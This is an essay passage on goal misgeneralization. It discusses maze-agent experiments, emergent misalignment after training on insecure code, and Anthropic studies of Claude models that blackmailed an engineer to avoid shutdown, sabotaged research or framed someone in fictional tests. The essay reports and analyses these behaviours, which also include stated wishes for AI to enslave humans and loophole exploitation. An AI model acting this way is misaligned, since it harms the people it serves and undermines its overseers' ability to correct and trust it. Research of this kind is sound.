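CoinRun has already confirmed that goals can separate, but it says less about the other three, because it was one game with one ambiguity.

### Hundreds of agents in a maze

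Brown and Young studied a much larger set of ambiguities. Their agents moved around mazes of eight by eight squares, looking for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. With three colours and four shapes, there were 12 possible goals.

Brown and Young trained 12 agents, each on a different goal. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 108 agents with different training histories. Another 190 agents had a distractor, an object that earned no reward, in their mazes during at least one stage of training.

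In the tests, each maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced every pair 100 times.

This design separates features that always went together in training. An agent rewarded for reaching a red cross could have found it by color or shape alone, and never had to choose between a blue cross and a red ring.

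The agents could have behaved erratically in these tests, but mostly they didn't. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess federations rate players. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the scores of two objects, then

$$P(\text{agent chooses A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent trained to find one object had therefore acquired fairly consistent preferences among objects it had never seen together.

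### Which feature wins?

Good training performance isn't enough to identify an agent's goal, as two agents with the same kind of network and the same training algorithm show. Each was rewarded for reaching a red object. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

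Across all the agents, shape usually mattered more than colour, as earlier research on this type of image-processing network would suggest. But the diamond had less influence than red or blue. Crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

The idea that agents pursue the most available cue can easily become circular, because if an agent goes for crosses, we can always say afterwards that crosses must have been the most available cue. To test the idea, we need to measure availability in some agents and use the result to predict what others will do. Brown and Young did this, and animal traps would not have helped them measure availability.

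### What earlier training leaves behind

When agents were trained in two stages with a different goal in each, the first goal often persisted after the second stage. An agent trained to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly valued blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only to find red crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one.

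Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which each feature has a value and an object is worth the sum of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a target. In a simplified version, the features of that object share whatever value is still missing in proportion to how noticeable they are. If $k$ is a feature's noticeability and the target is 3, then training on a red cross changes the value of red by

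$$\Delta V_{\text{red}} = \frac{k_{\text{red}}}{k_{\text{red}} + k_{\text{cross}}} \left(3 - V_{\text{red}} - V_{\text{cross}}\right)$$

Suppose that $k$ is 2 for crosses and 1 for both red and diamonds, which is close to the proportions Brown and Young estimated. (The target is invented.) One agent trains only on a red cross. Another trains on a red diamond first:

| Feature | Value after a red cross only | Value after a red diamond, then a red cross |
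|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 2 |
| Cross | 2 | 1 |
| Diamond | 0 | 1.5 |
| Red cross in total | 3 | 3 |

The red cross is worth 3 to both agents, so they should do equally well at the end of training. But if blue and rings are worth nothing to either agent, the first prefers a blue cross to a red ring, and the second prefers the ring. The second agent also values a red diamond at 3.5, slightly more than the red cross it has just trained on.

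The idea for the model came from research on how animals learn, and it closely resembles the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning. The Rescorla–Wagner model explains why a rat that already expects a shock after a noise learns little about a light that is later added to the noise, because the noise already predicts the shock. The second agent learns less about crosses for much the same reason. Here an analogy usefully suggested what to test, though it came from laboratory studies of learning and not from animal traps.

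### How well could the researchers predict the agents?

The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. Given only an agent's training history, the model predicted with 87.7% accuracy which of two objects the agent would reach more often, again leaving out near-ties. A version given only the last stage of training was 77.3% accurate.

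The 87.7% comes from agents that Brown and Young had also used to fit the model, which could make the model look better than it is. But when they held out a quarter of the training histories, the model's average error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. The error measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted agents with two stages much better than random guessing did.

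The order of training mattered less than I expected from the case above. Reversing the two stages could change an agent's preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but a version of the model that ignored order was 87.1% accurate overall.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to predict goal misgeneralization before it happens, but they come from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent. Brown and Young knew which features to measure because they had drawn the objects themselves. Nobody has a similar list of features for a language model, and a language model's goals may not be sums of simple features.

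### When wider experience helps

Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels helped, and so did the search for high-regret mazes, because both gave the agent distinguishing cases.

Brown and Young's results show that more varied training doesn't always narrow down a goal. Agents whose training goals had covered more colours and shapes went on to pursue more kinds of objects. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses, with no distractors, gained the new goal but kept the old one, because it met no blue diamonds in the second stage and so never learned to ignore them.

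*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that variety also helped in the safety training of Anthropic's Claude models. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, such as a way to send emails. The researchers later added descriptions of tools to some of these chats and made the background instructions more varied. The tools were no use for the users' requests, which stayed the same, but the model still improved faster on tests in which an AI agent had a chance to do something harmful.

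One possible explanation is that the original training did not distinguish "behave well in a plain chat" from "behave well", and that the presence of tools was enough to start separating them. If so, developers can sometimes break an accidental link without building a full example of the situation that worries them. But the improvement was small, and somebody still had to suspect that tools mattered.

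### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Some language-model results don't resemble any animal trap. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in seemingly unrelated areas. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported this in 2025 after training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions they had selected.

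They also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model did not become broadly misaligned. Broad misalignment apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. A language model has learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of people and characters. Training it to secretly write unsafe code may make it act more like a character who would do that, even in conversations unrelated to code.

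Nothing in the biology of traps would have led us to predict emergent misalignment. Animals can also change in several ways at once. For example, cockroaches that find glucose bitter refuse bait and have trouble mating. But both effects follow from the taste of glucose, and we wouldn't expect a cockroach that avoids glucose to become more aggressive.

It isn't a standard case of goal misgeneralization either, since the researchers deliberately trained the model to do something bad. But the bad behavior spread surprisingly far. Brown and Young cite related work in which models that learned to exploit loopholes in harmless tasks went on to misbehave elsewhere. They also cite a 2026 study that found common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only in certain contexts. A developer who tested the model only in other contexts could wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

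### Training on examples and training on reasons

Good behaviour can spread too. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

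Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas, with answers in which it did the right thing, helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the answers also discussed the model's ethics and values. The researchers got such answers by adding instructions about values when they generated the examples, then removing those instructions before training.

Another experiment used "difficult advice" examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model advises them. The model has no tools and no chance to blackmail anyone.

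| Training examples | Amount of text, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good actions and reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same approach with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

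Training on the advice examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the tests. It also gave the best overall result in a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests raised the test scores but did not improve results on the held-out audits.

A developer who looked only at the three tests would see almost no difference between the last two rows of the table. The same problem arose with the two maze agents and with Rzóska's rats, which had learned to avoid a food rather than the poison in it.

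The advice training worked mostly because of the quality of the answers, not because giving advice is so different from blackmail. For the final version of the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the advice training did very little, and the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

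Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Together these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when a model's safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test that supports this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

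A model trained on such documents might learn to recite good values without acting on them. Models that knew the constitution better tended to blackmail less, which is some evidence against this. But they gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, so the training hadn't fully taught them to treat Claude's beliefs as their own. The tests also used fictional scenarios, and the models could have behaved differently because they recognized they were being tested.

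This remedy could not have come from studying animal traps, because a moth can't be given reasons. It is less clear why the remedy works. A reason may apply to more situations than an example does, or these answers may have been better written. Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't fully explain several of their results and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

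### How reliably does alignment training carry over?

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models, partly to predict how training will affect alignment.

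Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to distant situations, though their results also include a clear case of poor generalization. Lindsey argues that developers can't count on training to carry over, which is consistent with these findings.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But researchers already knew how to measure all of these problems. An agent can't test one method after another on a failure nobody has thought of, because there is no benchmark to measure how well each one works.

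I think alignment training can generalize widely, but we can't yet predict when it will. Brown and Young could predict most of the maze agents' preferences from their training history. We have no comparable way to predict the preferences of language models, and this seems more useful to worry about than whether they resemble moths.

### Is there one mechanism behind all proxy failures?

Some researchers think the similarities between animals, institutions and AI are more than illustrative. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) propose a general theory of what they call proxy failure. Their first example also involves people trying to get rid of rats.

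In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared an outbreak of plague and paid for every dead rat. The corpses piled up, so the officials started paying for tails instead. People soon noticed live rats without tails in the city, perhaps because catchers had released them to breed. Some residents started farming rats. When the scheme ended, the farmers let their now worthless rats go, and the city had more rats than before.

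In the theory's terms, such cases involve a regulator with a goal, which in Hanoi was fewer rats. The regulator rewards or selects agents according to a proxy, such as the number of tails they deliver. Agents can be people, businesses, peacocks or patterns of activity in a brain, and they don't need to do anything. The regulator doesn't need to be conscious, so a peahen choosing a mate counts as one.

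John and colleagues argue that two conditions together create a pressure for the proxy and the goal to come apart:

1. The proxy has consequences for the agents, through reward or selection.
2. The system is complex enough that there are ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal.

Paying for rat tails encourages people to farm rats if farming one takes less effort than catching one. The same pressure can arise even when nobody is trying to cheat, because selection will favour whatever raises the proxy most easily. This pressure doesn't always make the proxy fail. For example, if a peahen's choice of showy males gave her weaker chicks, selection would also act against her preference. John and colleagues expect proxies to fail more often in more complex systems, but say that this still needs rigorous testing.

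When developers train a model on human ratings, the model can earn higher ratings by becoming more convincing without becoming more correct. More training can make this kind of specification gaming worse even if the situation stays the same.

CoinRun doesn't fit so well. Nothing in the training levels favoured running right over getting the coin, except perhaps that running right was easier to learn. More training on those levels wouldn't have made the agent start missing coins there, and the failure appeared only when researchers moved the coin.

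John and colleagues write that a proxy can reflect only the limited set of environments in which it developed, which for AI is the training environment. It might not match the goal in countless other environments, so even a random change can make the two diverge. This is true of CoinRun, but a random change is different from a pressure that drives the proxy and the goal apart.

| Case | Stand-in for the goal | Does anything gain by raising the stand-in alone? |
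|---|---|---|
| Rats in Hanoi | Tails delivered | Yes, the people who farm rats |
| Training on human ratings | Ratings | Yes, training favours weights that produce convincing answers |
| Bolas spider | Scent of a female moth | Yes, a spider that copies the scent catches more males |
| CoinRun | Position at the right-hand end | No, in training it earns the same as getting the coin |
| Moth at a street lamp | Brightest light, as a guide to which way is up | No, the lamp gains nothing from the moth |

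Unlike the usual comparison, the theory therefore groups designed traps with specification gaming, because in both something benefits from the gap between the proxy and the goal. CoinRun and the street lamp are alike only in the weaker sense that a link between proxy and goal held in one environment and broke in another. That similarity is real, but it doesn't give us a single mechanism for predicting one case from the other.

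Jonathan Bartlett, in a commentary published with John and colleagues' article, objects that they treat two kinds of selection as the same. A person can choose an action because of a result they expect later, whereas natural selection favours only what works now and will remove a trait that would have been useful after a few more changes. Bartlett also thinks the theory needs an objective way to identify the goals of systems that nobody designed, because otherwise an investigator can choose a purpose to suit the case.

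The point about foresight seems right, and AI training involves selection both with and without it. Gradient descent has no foresight, because it follows the slope at the current weights. Developers do, and can add examples now to prevent a failure they expect later. A trained system may have some too. Rat farmers needed foresight to feed their animals for weeks before they had any tails to sell. An AI system that can plan could likewise find ways to raise its score that involve a loss at first, which a search without foresight would be unlikely to find.
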